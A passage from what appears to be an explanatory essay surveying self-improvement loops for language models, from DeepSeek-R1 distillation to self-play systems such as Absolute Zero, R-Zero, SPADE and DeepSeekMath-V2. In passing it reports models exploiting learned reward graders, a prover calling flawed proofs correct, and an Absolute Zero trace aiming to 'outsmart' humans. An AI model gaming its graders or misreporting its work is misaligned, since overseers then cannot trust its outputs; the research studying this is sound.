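For the larger collection, DeepSeek had the model from the first round of reinforcement learning answer each question several times and kept only the correct responses. This produced about 600,000 samples, nearly all in mathematics and programming. Another 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. The whole collection holds about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% as many as the base model was trained on.

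Dev3 is the most relevant row to an AlphaGo-like loop. It was trained to copy selected answers from an earlier model, and it scored higher than Dev2, the model at the end of the previous round of reinforcement learning. Selecting the answers had made the student better than its teacher. But the whole sequence added less than two points to R1-Zero's AIME score, and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad the final R1 scored 78.8%, below R1-Zero's 88.1%. The large gains were in programming and in following users' requests.

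The method becomes unreliable when rules cannot score the output, as with an essay. In the last stage, DeepSeek therefore used trained networks to score responses to general requests, but only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led the model to exploit them.

### Teaching smaller models

DeepSeek then trained six smaller models from other developers' open Qwen and Llama families to imitate the same 800,000 samples. It used no reinforcement learning on these models. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the AIME, three times GPT-4o's score, but did much worse than GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on the AIME.

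DeepSeek also ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model to test whether a small model could perform as well without distillation.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, direct reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's samples | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
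| R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

Once the teacher had been trained, distillation took less compute and gave better results than reinforcement learning on the small model. The student was still not as good as R1. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Small models also often fail to learn a large model's more intricate reasoning by imitating it directly, according to findings cited in *Marco-o1 v2* (2025).

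The smaller models distilled from R1 still need to write out long reasoning, unlike AlphaGo Zero's raw network, which can choose a move without search. The mathematics samples they were trained on averaged about 6,100 tokens, so the compute saving comes from running a smaller network.

### Specialists merged into one model

Later open releases use distillation to combine skills. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model describes training separate specialists from one base model, each with heavy reinforcement learning in a field such as mathematics, programming or web search. The specialists then generate training data for a single general model. DeepSeek found that this model was only slightly weaker than each specialist in its own field, and that more reinforcement learning closed the gap. The Chinese company Zhipu AI used a similar method earlier that year for GLM-4.5, with experts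 in reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation.

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, described in a report of early 2026, transfers the knowledge differently. The student writes its own responses, and the specialist for that field scores each token by how likely the specialist would have been to write it. The student therefore gets feedback on every token instead of only at the end of the response, much as AlphaGo Zero had a target for every move and R1-Zero did not. However, AlphaGo Zero's targets came from a search that was stronger than any existing player, while the student's come from a specialist that developers must first train by slower means.

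Merging gives a model a wider range of skills, but it does not by itself improve the strongest one. For improvements to compound, the merged model would have to become the starting point for stronger specialists, whose output would train a better general model, and so on.

### How many generations the published loops have run

Researchers have run short loops of this kind. STaR ran for dozens of rounds on a small model, whose score in school mathematics levelled off while still low. rStar-Math ran for four rounds. DeepSeek used R1-Zero's traces to train Dev2, then used Dev2's answers to train R1. For agent tasks, Zhipu AI trained GLM-4.5 with reinforcement learning until progress slowed, retrained the starting model on the improved model's responses, and then resumed reinforcement learning with harder tasks.

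All of these loops kept returning to the same pre-trained model or one of the same size. No published pipeline appears to match the loop that Gwern and Ord described, in which every generation brings a stronger base model and large gains, though companies rarely publish how they train their leading models.

A loose version of this loop may also be happening by accident. DeepSeek trained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books, but it noticed that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. Any company that trains on the recent web also trains on some of its competitors' output, without the checking that makes a deliberate loop work.

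### New ability, or ability brought out

R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that it learned to solve problems the base model couldn't, or that training made it solve more often the problems the base model already solved occasionally. The difference matters for takeoff because a loop that only makes rare successes common must stop improving once it has brought out all the abilities the base model already had, while a loop that creates new abilities might keep going.

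Yue and colleagues (2025), at Tsinghua University, tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models up to hundreds of attempts at each question and counted a question as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more questions than their base models when allowed one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when allowed many.

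An invented example shows how this can happen. A base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 questions on any attempt. After training, it has a 90% chance on 60 of them and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per question, the base model solves 5 on average and the trained model solves 54. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the chance of success on one attempt. With 100 attempts, the base model's chance on each question is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%, so it solves nearly all of them. The trained model is stuck at 60. It has become far more reliable and has lost some of its range.

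DeepSeek's account partly supports this interpretation. *DeepSeek-R1* says that the base model had seen much mathematical and programming text, which let it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. In early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, the same training did not meaningfully improve AIME results, and the responses grew longer and more repetitive. STaR also needed a sufficiently capable starting model. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not use the method to improve even on arithmetic.

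Base models might already have been trained on the output of earlier reasoning models, so DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions. So a model can learn this style of reasoning without copying it from o1. The test doesn't rule out that the model drew on human reasoning in its training text. Indeed, this 7-billion-parameter model, trained specially on mathematics, succeeded where DeepSeek's earlier model of the same size had failed.

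Researchers replying to Yue and colleagues have questioned both the measure and the length of training. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues inspected some traces by hand and found valid reasoning behind successes on hard problems, so luck does not explain all of them. But Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct, and found that the trained model kept its lead even with many attempts.

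Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), at NVIDIA, argued in *ProRL* that most experiments had stopped too early and used too few kinds of problem. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model could not solve in any number of attempts. In mathematics, where the starting model was already strong, the range of problems the model could solve often stayed the same or shrank. The starting model was one of the students DeepSeek had trained on R1's samples, so it had already learned from a much larger teacher.

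The models that proved open problems in 2026 could not have found those proofs in their training text. But the proofs don't show how much of the models' ability came from reinforcement learning, because nobody has published results for the underlying base models with the same number of attempts.

The two sets of results may be compatible. A model can't learn directly from a problem when all 16 of its attempts fail, but it can learn from a slightly easier one and then return to the harder one. STaR's arithmetic experiments show a simple case of this. Without hints, the model learned to add numbers of a given length only after it had mastered numbers one digit shorter. When Zelikman and colleagues later introduced longer sums, it could solve many with nine or ten digits, which it had never seen in training. People had supplied the method of addition in the worked examples, but after training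 in the loop, the model could apply it to sums well beyond the original model's ability.

To keep extending its range in this way, a reasoning model needs problems slightly harder than those it can already solve. In Go, the network played against itself, so its opponent got stronger whenever it improved. R1-Zero instead trained on a fixed set of questions, which it went through about 1.6 times.

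## Language models that set their own tasks

Since 2025, several groups have had language models write their own tasks to try to maintain a supply of suitably difficult ones. Dong and Ma did this in Lean, where a program checks every proof. Outside formal mathematics, researchers need another way to check the model's answers or show it the results of its actions.

### Absolute Zero: a Python interpreter as referee

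Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model in two roles. As proposer, it writes short Python programs and inputs for them. The interpreter runs each program and records the output. As solver, the same model then answers one of three kinds of question:

1. Given the program and the input, what is the output?
2. Given the program and the output, what input could have produced it?
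3. Given a short description and some pairs of inputs and outputs, what is the program?

Suppose the proposer writes a program that returns the second-smallest number in a list, with the input [7, 3, 9]. The interpreter returns 7. If the solver has to find an input that produces 7, [1, 7, 8] is also correct, because the interpreter checks only the output. The proposer never has to know the answer to its own question, so it can set problems that it cannot yet solve reliably.

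A proposed program must run without errors, avoid modules that could damage the computer, and give the same output when run twice. Zhao and colleagues excluded programs with random results because answers could not be graded against a single stored output. Running a program twice does not catch every such case, since a program that simulates a coin toss would pass half the time.

The solver's reward depends on whether its answer is correct. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

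1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails

A task that the solver gets right once in ten attempts earns 0.9, and one that it gets right half the time earns 0.5. The rule therefore favours the hardest tasks that the solver sometimes completes over those it completes half the time, which Patel argues carry the most information.

Zhao and colleagues started the loop with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the loop trained the model only on programs. Some of the tests are small, such as the 2024 AIME, where the score rose from two correct answers out of 30 (6.7%) to six (20%).

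The best earlier model of this size in the comparison trained on 57,000 human-selected problems and scored 48.6. But when Absolute Zero started from the same model, the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 46.8, so training on the human-selected problems still worked slightly better.

Larger coder models gained more, improving by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B, which started out much weaker, gained only 3.2. The loop used no outside problems, but it depended heavily on what the model had learned from human text and code in pre-training.

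Training the proposer also made a relatively small difference. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model still scored 45.4, achieving about four-fifths of the full gain. The proposer wasn't trained to propose tasks, but it was still the current version of the model, so its tasks could change as the solver improved. Limiting the tasks to predicting outputs lowered the score further, to 43.3.

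The Llama model also produced a few worrying reasoning traces. The stated aim in one was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues concluded that people still need to oversee such a loop, even if they no longer write its tasks.

### R-Zero: answers by majority vote

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one model. One copy, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and the other, the Solver, answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as the correct one, so the method does not need the interpreter.

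If p is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the Challenger's reward is

1 − 2 × |p − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. In each round, the Challenger trains first and then writes 8,000 questions. The Solver trains on those where between three and seven of its ten answers agreed, and earns a reward whenever it matches the majority answer.

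The table shows average scores on mathematics tests for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

| Parameters | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

The largest model made more than four-fifths of its gain in the first round, and its score fell in the fourth. (Another table in the paper gives its third-round score as 49.9.) The smaller models peaked earlier.

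Huang and colleagues also checked 200 of the Challenger's questions from each of the first three rounds, using GPT-4o's answers as the reference. The majority answer was right 79% of the time in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o also makes mistakes. The questions became harder, as intended. The first-round Solver answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's.

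Harder questions made R-Zero's grading less accurate. By the third round, more than a third of the answers the Solver was trained to match were wrong, and training a model on its own errors can reinforce them. Self-play in Go avoids this problem because the rules determine who won, however strong the opponent is.

The early rounds of R-Zero still helped when combined with human-labelled data. Reinforcement learning on the labelled data alone brought the 4-billion-parameter model to 49.0, about the same as R-Zero's best result. Combining the data with two rounds of R-Zero brought it to 51.3, but a third round lowered this to 49.6.

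Later projects changed parts of the design. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the Challenger sees a few human-written examples and the Solver also trains on some human problems. *MM-Zero* (2026) describes a loop for models that read images as well as text. Average accuracy in that loop was still rising in the fifth round, when it reached 56.6%, so a decline by the fourth round is not inevitable.

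### Simple games with a copy of the model

Games avoid R-Zero's grading problem because their rules determine who wins. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained one language model by having it play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a betting game with three cards. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move. Training then made the winner's reasoning and moves more likely and the loser's less likely, without tree search.

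Some roles in a game, such as moving first, have a built-in advantage, so Liu and colleagues subtracted the average result for the player's role from each result. If the first player at tic-tac-toe averages +0.4 and the second −0.4, a win worth 1 earns the first player 0.6 and the second 1.4. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only its moves, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

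With the correction, 400 training steps raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight mathematics, science and general knowledge tests from 34.0 to 44.5. Training the model instead to copy 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the average only to 39.7.

Liu and colleagues also trained a model against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Its win rate rose from zero to 62.5%, but it improved less on the reasoning tests, apparently because it had found weaknesses in that opponent. In self-play, the model won between 50% and 53% of its games against a version from 16 steps earlier, so the two stayed evenly matched.

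Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the average score to 43.4, nearly as high as training on all three games. A game with three cards can't teach much mathematics, so the training probably strengthened habits the base model already had. Liu and colleagues used another model to look for such habits and found case-by-case analysis in about 70% of both the game traces and the mathematics solutions late in training. A model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers gained only 1.4 points from the games.

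These games also soon stop getting harder as the opponent improves, because a perfect player never loses at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker has a known optimal strategy. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* applies competitive games more broadly. It reports that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved at mathematics, coding and following instructions by competing with itself, without additional data.

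### Search programs as teachers

In SPIRAL, the model learned only from the result of each game. Molfetta and colleagues instead used tree search to give a language model a target for every decision. They used a separate frozen, MuZero-style search program for each of four small games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. For each position, the program made 50 search passes, and software described in words the move it chose, an alternative and the opponent's likely reply. Molfetta and colleagues replayed these lines under the rules of the game and discarded any record they could not reproduce.

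The language model then answered from the board alone, while a frozen copy was also given the search record. Training moved the first model's probability for each token towards the frozen copy's. To find out how much the search contributed, Molfetta and colleagues repeated the procedure with moves from a bot that followed simple rules.

| Training given to Qwen3-4B-Base | Average on six mathematics tests | Wins in unseen games |
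|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1 | 15% |
| Copying the search records directly | 30.3 | 20% |
| Guidance based on the simple bot | 33.9 | 35% |
| Guidance based on tree search | 36.6 | 45% |

The simple bot produced most of the improvement. Tree search added another 2.7 points in mathematics and 10 percentage points in games. The win rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests there were few test games.

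The benefit also depended on the student. With Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode on, training raised its win rate on unseen games from 53.7% to 62.7%, but its mathematics average barely changed, from 74.9 to 75.0. SPIRAL similarly found only a small gain with a model that could already reason at length.

The search programs stayed fixed while the student learned from them, so this setup has only half of AlphaGo Zero's loop. The teaching would have to end once the student had learned all it could from the programs.

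Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *π-Play*, let the teacher improve too. Their models answer questions with the help of a search engine. An examiner looks up facts, builds a question from them and keeps a record of its steps. The teacher sees this record, which makes its answers more accurate, and the student sees only the question. The student learns from whether its final answer is correct and from the teacher's probabilities for each token. After each update, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's:

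teacher = (1 − τ) × teacher + τ × student

where τ sets the size of the step. The record amplifies the teacher, the student distills the result, and the better student then improves the teacher.

With Qwen3-8B, this method averaged 40.0% on seven question-answering tests, compared with 39.3% for the best conventional self-play method and 34.7% for an agent trained on human questions. Zhang and colleagues report that it learned two to three times as fast as conventional self-play, so the main benefit was speed. The method is a more limited form of amplification than tree search because the teacher's advantage comes from being shown how the examiner built the question, whereas tree search can discover better moves without being shown them.

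### Planting and repairing bugs

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, questioned how far a loop like Absolute Zero could go. Someone who could interact only with a Python interpreter might learn everything about Python, they argued, but not the much larger body of knowledge contained in real software. Wei and colleagues, most of them at Meta, therefore had a model practise on existing code repositories:

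1. The model explores a repository, works out how to run its tests, and deletes or changes code so that some tests fail.
2. It removes or weakens tests to hide the bug.
3. Software runs the tests to confirm that the bug is real. It also restores each changed file on its own, and rejects the bug unless every restoration makes at least one failing test pass.
4. The same model, in a separate session, receives the damaged code and the missing tests and tries to repair the program.
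5. Some failed repairs become new bugs for the model to fix.

Before grading a repair, the software restores the original test files so that the model cannot succeed by editing them. It also deletes the repository's history, where the model could have found the original code.

A bug that fails the checks earns −1. The reward for a valid bug falls as more repairs succeed, as in Absolute Zero, but it is negative for bugs that are easy or impossible to repair. The table compares the main reward for setting a task in three of these systems. For R-Zero, the first column refers to the share of answers that match the most common one.

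| Share of attempts that succeed | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Self-play SWE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | – | −0.8 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.62 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |

Absolute Zero and Self-play SWE-RL can favour tasks that the solver rarely completes, since running the code shows which attempts were right. R-Zero has no such check, so it has to aim for easier questions. If only one answer in ten agrees with the one it treats as correct, the question may be ambiguous or that answer may be wrong.

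Self-play SWE-RL raised the starting model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The resulting model consistently scored higher than a version trained on the same repositories with human bug descriptions and tests. Its skill carried over to the benchmarks even though they describe bugs in ordinary language, which the self-play tasks never did. The two roles trained together throughout, so the process has no separate rounds.

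A model trained only on bugs from earlier in the process did worse than one that kept making new bugs. Given a plain instruction to make bugs, the model settled on trivial one-line changes, so Wei and colleagues told it to delete larger pieces of code or undo past improvements.

The loop needed no human descriptions of bugs, but people had written the repositories it used and supplied most of the knowledge in them. The tests are also an imperfect substitute for the win signal in Go.

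### SPADE: writing the environment as well as the task

A repository is a fixed setting for creating problems. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended the SPIRAL work by having a model write the setting too. The model serves as both the designer, which writes a complete environment as a Python program, and the agent that acts in it.

Each program has a function that sets up the starting state and another that takes the agent's action and returns what happens next and any reward. In a word-guessing game, for example, the first function would choose a secret word and the second would return which letters of a guess were right. For practice with software tools, the designer writes a simulated database, tools that change it, and three to five user requests with a check for each.

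A low success rate doesn't show whether an environment is difficult or impossible. The designer therefore writes a hint with each one, and the agent tries the task with and without it:

regret = average reward with the hint − average reward without it

In one generated task, the agent averaged 0.30 alone and 0.65 with the hint, for a regret of 0.35. Regret is low when the agent does well both times, because it has already mastered the task, or when it fails both times, in which case the task may be impossible. The designer's reward is weighted 40% on regret and 60% on whether the agent wins about half the time without help.

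Liu and colleagues ran 400 steps with 24 environments per step. The designer replaced the set every four steps for games, giving about 100 generations of environments, and every eight steps for tool use, giving about 50. The researchers compared the games version with training on 400 human-built environments, whose difficulty adjusts but whose underlying tasks stay the same.

| Model | Before | Human-built environments | SPADE |
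|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.8 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50.2 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

These are averages over eight tests. Four of the tests use automatically generated puzzles, which resemble the training games more than the other tests do, and they account for about four-fifths of the largest model's gain. That model's score on the 2025 AIME rose only from 61.5% to 62.8%. In the tool-use version, the same model improved from 62.0% to 75.9% on ACEBench-Agent, which tests multi-step work with simulated tools.

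The designer needed outside material. Each time it wrote an environment, it read a passage from a collection of 15,000 human-written documents on mathematics and science. Without these documents, the largest model reached only 53.5, and at one point the designer produced the same maze task 41 times in a row. By one measure of diversity, 100 environments written with the documents were equivalent to 68 entirely different ones, compared with four for 100 written without them.

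It also needed a record of earlier environments, each marked with how much the agent could still learn from it. Without this record, the score was 53.2. When Liu and colleagues removed both the record and the designer's training, the score fell to 40.5, nearly ten points below the untrained model. A fixed set of environments written by the stronger GPT-5.5 gave a score of 53.0, which suggests that adapting tasks to the learner mattered more than having a more capable model write them.

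SPADE still matched tasks to the learner less efficiently than self-play does in Go. Even late in training, the agent won between 20% and 80% of the time in only about a third of the environment slots. The other slots were empty or held environments that were too easy or too hard. Liu and colleagues also note that the designer cannot write an environment more complex than its base model can express, so a larger model may eventually have to replace it.

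### How good a simulator is running code?

Running a program shows exactly what it does, and a computer can reset it and run it again. When the task is to repair that program, the simulator and the real task are the same. If a model writes the environment instead, the computer still follows the environment's rules exactly, but those rules may be wrong.

An agent trained in a simulated shop that accepts orders for out-of-stock goods will place orders that a real shop would reject. SPADE checks that each environment runs. For tool use, it also tests every success criterion from several starting states and has a language model check that the tools can meet the criteria. An unrealistic shop could pass all these checks. SPADE's results on outside tests show that its environments teach useful skills, which they can do without being accurate simulations.

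Running code also takes much longer than applying the rules of Go, which is why DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering. Good environments are expensive to build. Liu and colleagues cite reports that major AI companies were considering spending more than $1 billion a year on them, and that startups were raising at least $100 million each to supply them. Systems like SPADE could make environments cheaper to build, but someone would still have to check which ones were realistic.

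Another option is to train a model to predict what the world would do, as MuZero did for board games. Güzel and colleagues (2025), cited by Liu and colleagues, trained agents partly on sequences of events generated by such a model. The model could replace a resource-intensive simulator, but its predictions need checking against real outcomes, as MuZero's were when it continued to play real games. A language model that generated both the task and its consequences would have no outside check, much as R-Zero had none on its answers.

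Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, argue for changing real environments to suit AI agents. Websites often shuffle search results, personalise prices or respond at unpredictable speeds. People tolerate this, but it can derail an agent partway through a long task. Ding and Wang set four conditions for what they call a deterministic environment:

- The same request gives consistent results for a stated period.
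- Search results follow relevance to the request, without random or hostile reordering.
- The agent can check each result independently, for example against actual stock.
- Responses arrive within a stated time.

If each step succeeds with probability δ, and the steps are independent, an agent completes a task of k steps with probability

δ^k

Buying from a new supplier might take six steps, from finding candidates to confirming delivery. At 90% per step, the agent succeeds 53% of the time, and at 80% only 26%. The formula leaves out retries. If the agent could notice each failure and try once more with the same odds, the 90% success rate per step would rise to 99%, and the whole purchase would succeed about 94% of the time. Ding and Wang reply that retries take time and count against a limit on requests.

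Their larger claim is that real commerce should teach agents more than simulations or self-generated data, because a cleared payment or a delivered shipment is evidence that doesn't come from a model. They work for Alibaba, which runs large online marketplaces, and they propose experiments to test the claim but don't report results. Real commerce would provide the realism that SPADE's programs may lack, but it would lose much of what made self-play fast in Go. An agent could place thousands of orders at once, but it would have to wait for the goods to arrive to learn how the orders turned out, and it could not return to the same moment to try a different supplier.

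## Loops in which a model is the grader

Conventional programs can check a Lean proof or run a set of tests, but they cannot judge whether a legal brief is persuasive or a business plan is sound. For most valuable work, the only automatic grader available is another model. Models can learn to exploit such graders, as R1 did. A loop with a model as grader can still improve the model being trained, but only while the grades contain information that model has not yet learned.

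### The gap between producing and checking

Many tasks are easier to check than to do. If this is true for a language model, it can write many answers, keep the ones it judges correct, and train on those. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model can gain this way. They define the gap between a producer f and a grader g as

gap(f, g) = average score of the answers g keeps − average score of all f's answers

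Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly and, as grader, keeps 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 32 right and 24 wrong, so 57% of the answers it keeps are right, a gap of 17 points over the original 40%. A grader that kept right and wrong answers at the same rate would produce no gap, however strict it was.

Filtering changes the odds of a correct answer by a simple rule:

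odds after = odds before × (share of right answers kept / share of wrong answers kept)

If the ratio stayed at 2, as in the example, and training transferred the whole gain each time, three rounds would take the model from 40% to 57%, then 73%, then 84%. In practice the ratio tends to fall, because each round removes the errors the grader can recognise and leaves the ones it can't, and the loop stops improving the model once the ratio reaches 1.

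Song and colleagues show that in each round a model gains at least the gap minus what training fails to transfer. Anthony, Tian and Barber identified the same two quantities in Hex, using tree search in place of a grader.

Song and colleagues tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and then graded them by giving a probability that an answer was correct, writing out its reasoning before giving a score, or comparing answers in a knockout tournament.

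In mathematics, almost no kind of grading helped the smallest models, although they answered some questions correctly. Among larger models that reasoned before scoring, the gain from grading grew with pre-training compute, measured as a share of the remaining room for improvement. When one model graded another, the gain grew with the grader's ability and shrank with the producer's, because a better producer makes subtler mistakes. A loop that improves only the producer therefore weakens its own training signal.

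The gap almost vanished on trivia questions. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of them correctly, and filtering its answers improved this by less than a third of a percentage point. A model usually needs the same fact to recognise the right answer to a trivia question as it does to produce it.

A short program can check a finished sudoku grid instantly, but only the largest models, with around 70 billion parameters, could improve by checking their own solutions to 4×4 puzzles. Qwen-2 72B solved 9% of the puzzles, and filtering raised this by 17 points. Song and colleagues think the smaller models' training text contained plenty of mathematical checking but little checking of sudoku. The gap therefore depends on both what the grader has learned and how hard the task is to check in principle.

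Song and colleagues repeated the loop on school mathematics problems, using Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size. The models also became less likely to produce at least one right answer in many attempts, much as Yue and colleagues later found with reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues suggest that the graders rejected some rare correct answers, so the models settled on wrong ones.

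### DeepSeekMath-V2: training the grader as well

If the producer catches up with the grader, developers can try to improve the grader too. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) did this for proofs written in ordinary language. Models trained only on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and tended to accept invalid proofs as correct, so the grader started with little advantage over the producer.

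Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete, rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. They then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and give it a score. The verifier's reward was

1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

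Under this rule, a verifier that gave a bad proof a score of 0 earned the full reward even if the fault it described didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the listed faults are real and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. The meta-verifier's average quality rating for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's proof scores remained as accurate as before.

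The prover then trained with the verifier's score as its reward. Asked to assess its own proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes. Shao and colleagues made honest assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-assessment × quality of self-assessment

A prover earns 0 for presenting a worthless proof as perfect, 0.24 for submitting the same proof with its faults correctly described, and 1 for a correct proof with an accurate assessment. The best strategy is to find and repair faults before submitting the proof.

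As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder for both the verifier and human experts to find. Shao and colleagues used extra computation to label these proofs:

1. The verifier writes many independent reports on a proof.
2. Several meta-verification checks examine each report that finds a fault, and a majority decides whether the report is valid.
3. If enough valid reports agree on the lowest score given, the proof gets that score. If no fault survives the checks, it scores 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.
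4. The verifier trains on the new labels.

Suppose the verifier has a 20% chance of catching a subtle mistake each time it writes a report. If the reports are independent, the chance that at least one of 16 identifies the mistake is 1 − 0.8^16, or about 97%. Training on the resulting labels should make the verifier more likely to catch similar mistakes in a single report. The grader therefore has its own amplification and distillation loop, alongside the prover's. The method also relies on faults being easier to confirm than to find.

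This procedure replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and the team found that the procedure's labels agreed well with expert judgments.

| Contest | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, plus partial credit on one | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 118 of 120 |

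The first two results meet the gold-medal standard, and the best human score in that year's Putnam was 90. Mathematicians graded the final proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores for the model it helped train. They required a great deal of search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 reports on each, then used the reports to write up to 512 improved proofs per round. It stopped after 16 rounds or once a proof passed all 64 checks.

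DeepSeekMath-V2 is good evidence that a loop can keep producing improvement with a model as grader, provided the grader improves too. But both graders started from human scores, and mathematicians largely agree on what makes a contest proof valid. Two rounds without human labels are also too few to show how long the automated labels would stay accurate. If every report misses a flaw, the proof gets a score of 1, and the verifier then learns to accept that flaw.

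### Training on majority answers

DeepSeekMath-V2 began with expert judgments, but some loops have no outside feedback. R-Zero, for example, treated a model's most common answer to a question as correct, and these labels became less accurate as the questions got harder.

*Beyond Self-Consistency* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested majority training on contest questions whose answers were hidden from the model. The training helped slightly on average. But on six of the 30 questions in the 2026 AIME, most of Qwen3-4B's 64 answers were the same wrong answer. Its answers to these six were right 5.7% of the time before training and 5.0% afterwards, and the majority answer remained wrong on all six.

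Their own method uses refinement instead of voting. The model sees its previous solution, described only as an earlier attempt, and solves the problem again. At each step it corrects a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability b. Accuracy x stops changing when corrections and new mistakes balance:

f × (1 − x) = b × x, so x = f / (f + b)

On two contests, Qwen3-4B corrected 3.8% of its wrong answers at each refinement step and changed 2.0% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, its accuracy can rise to about 65%. Ten steps raised it from 53.8% to 63.6%. Telling the model to look for errors raised accuracy only to 60.4%, because the model then corrected fewer wrong answers.

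To distill these gains, Wu and colleagues showed an earlier solution to a frozen copy of the original model, then trained the current model to match the frozen copy's probability for each token without seeing that solution. They also trained the current model to refine solutions better, using a solution one step further along. They ran 100 training updates, with the model generating new solutions as it improved.

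| Qwen3 parameters | Before | After majority training | After distilling refinements | The same, plus ten refinements per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 34.8% | 36.2% | 42.0% | 50.5% |
| 4 billion | 55.8% | 58.0% | 61.9% | 69.6% |
| 8 billion | 60.1% | 61.3% | 64.2% | 72.2% |

These figures are averages over five mathematics contests. On the six questions where the majority answer was initially wrong, the 4-billion-parameter model's individual answers improved from 5.7% to 12.8% correct, and the majority answer became correct on two. Some of the improvement carried over to new questions, as training on the 2026 AIME raised the average on three other contests by 2.4 points.

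Wu and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of the training moves the model's first answer towards the limit the original model would reach by refining forever. The measurements roughly agree: on the two contests with an estimated limit of 65%, the trained model averaged 67% after ten refinements, and the tests are too small to distinguish these figures. The method therefore seems to make existing ability much easier to reach, but the theory gives no reason to expect gains beyond that limit.

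### Copying without choosing

If a model trains on its own output with no grader, nothing selects the better responses. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects a model's character. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

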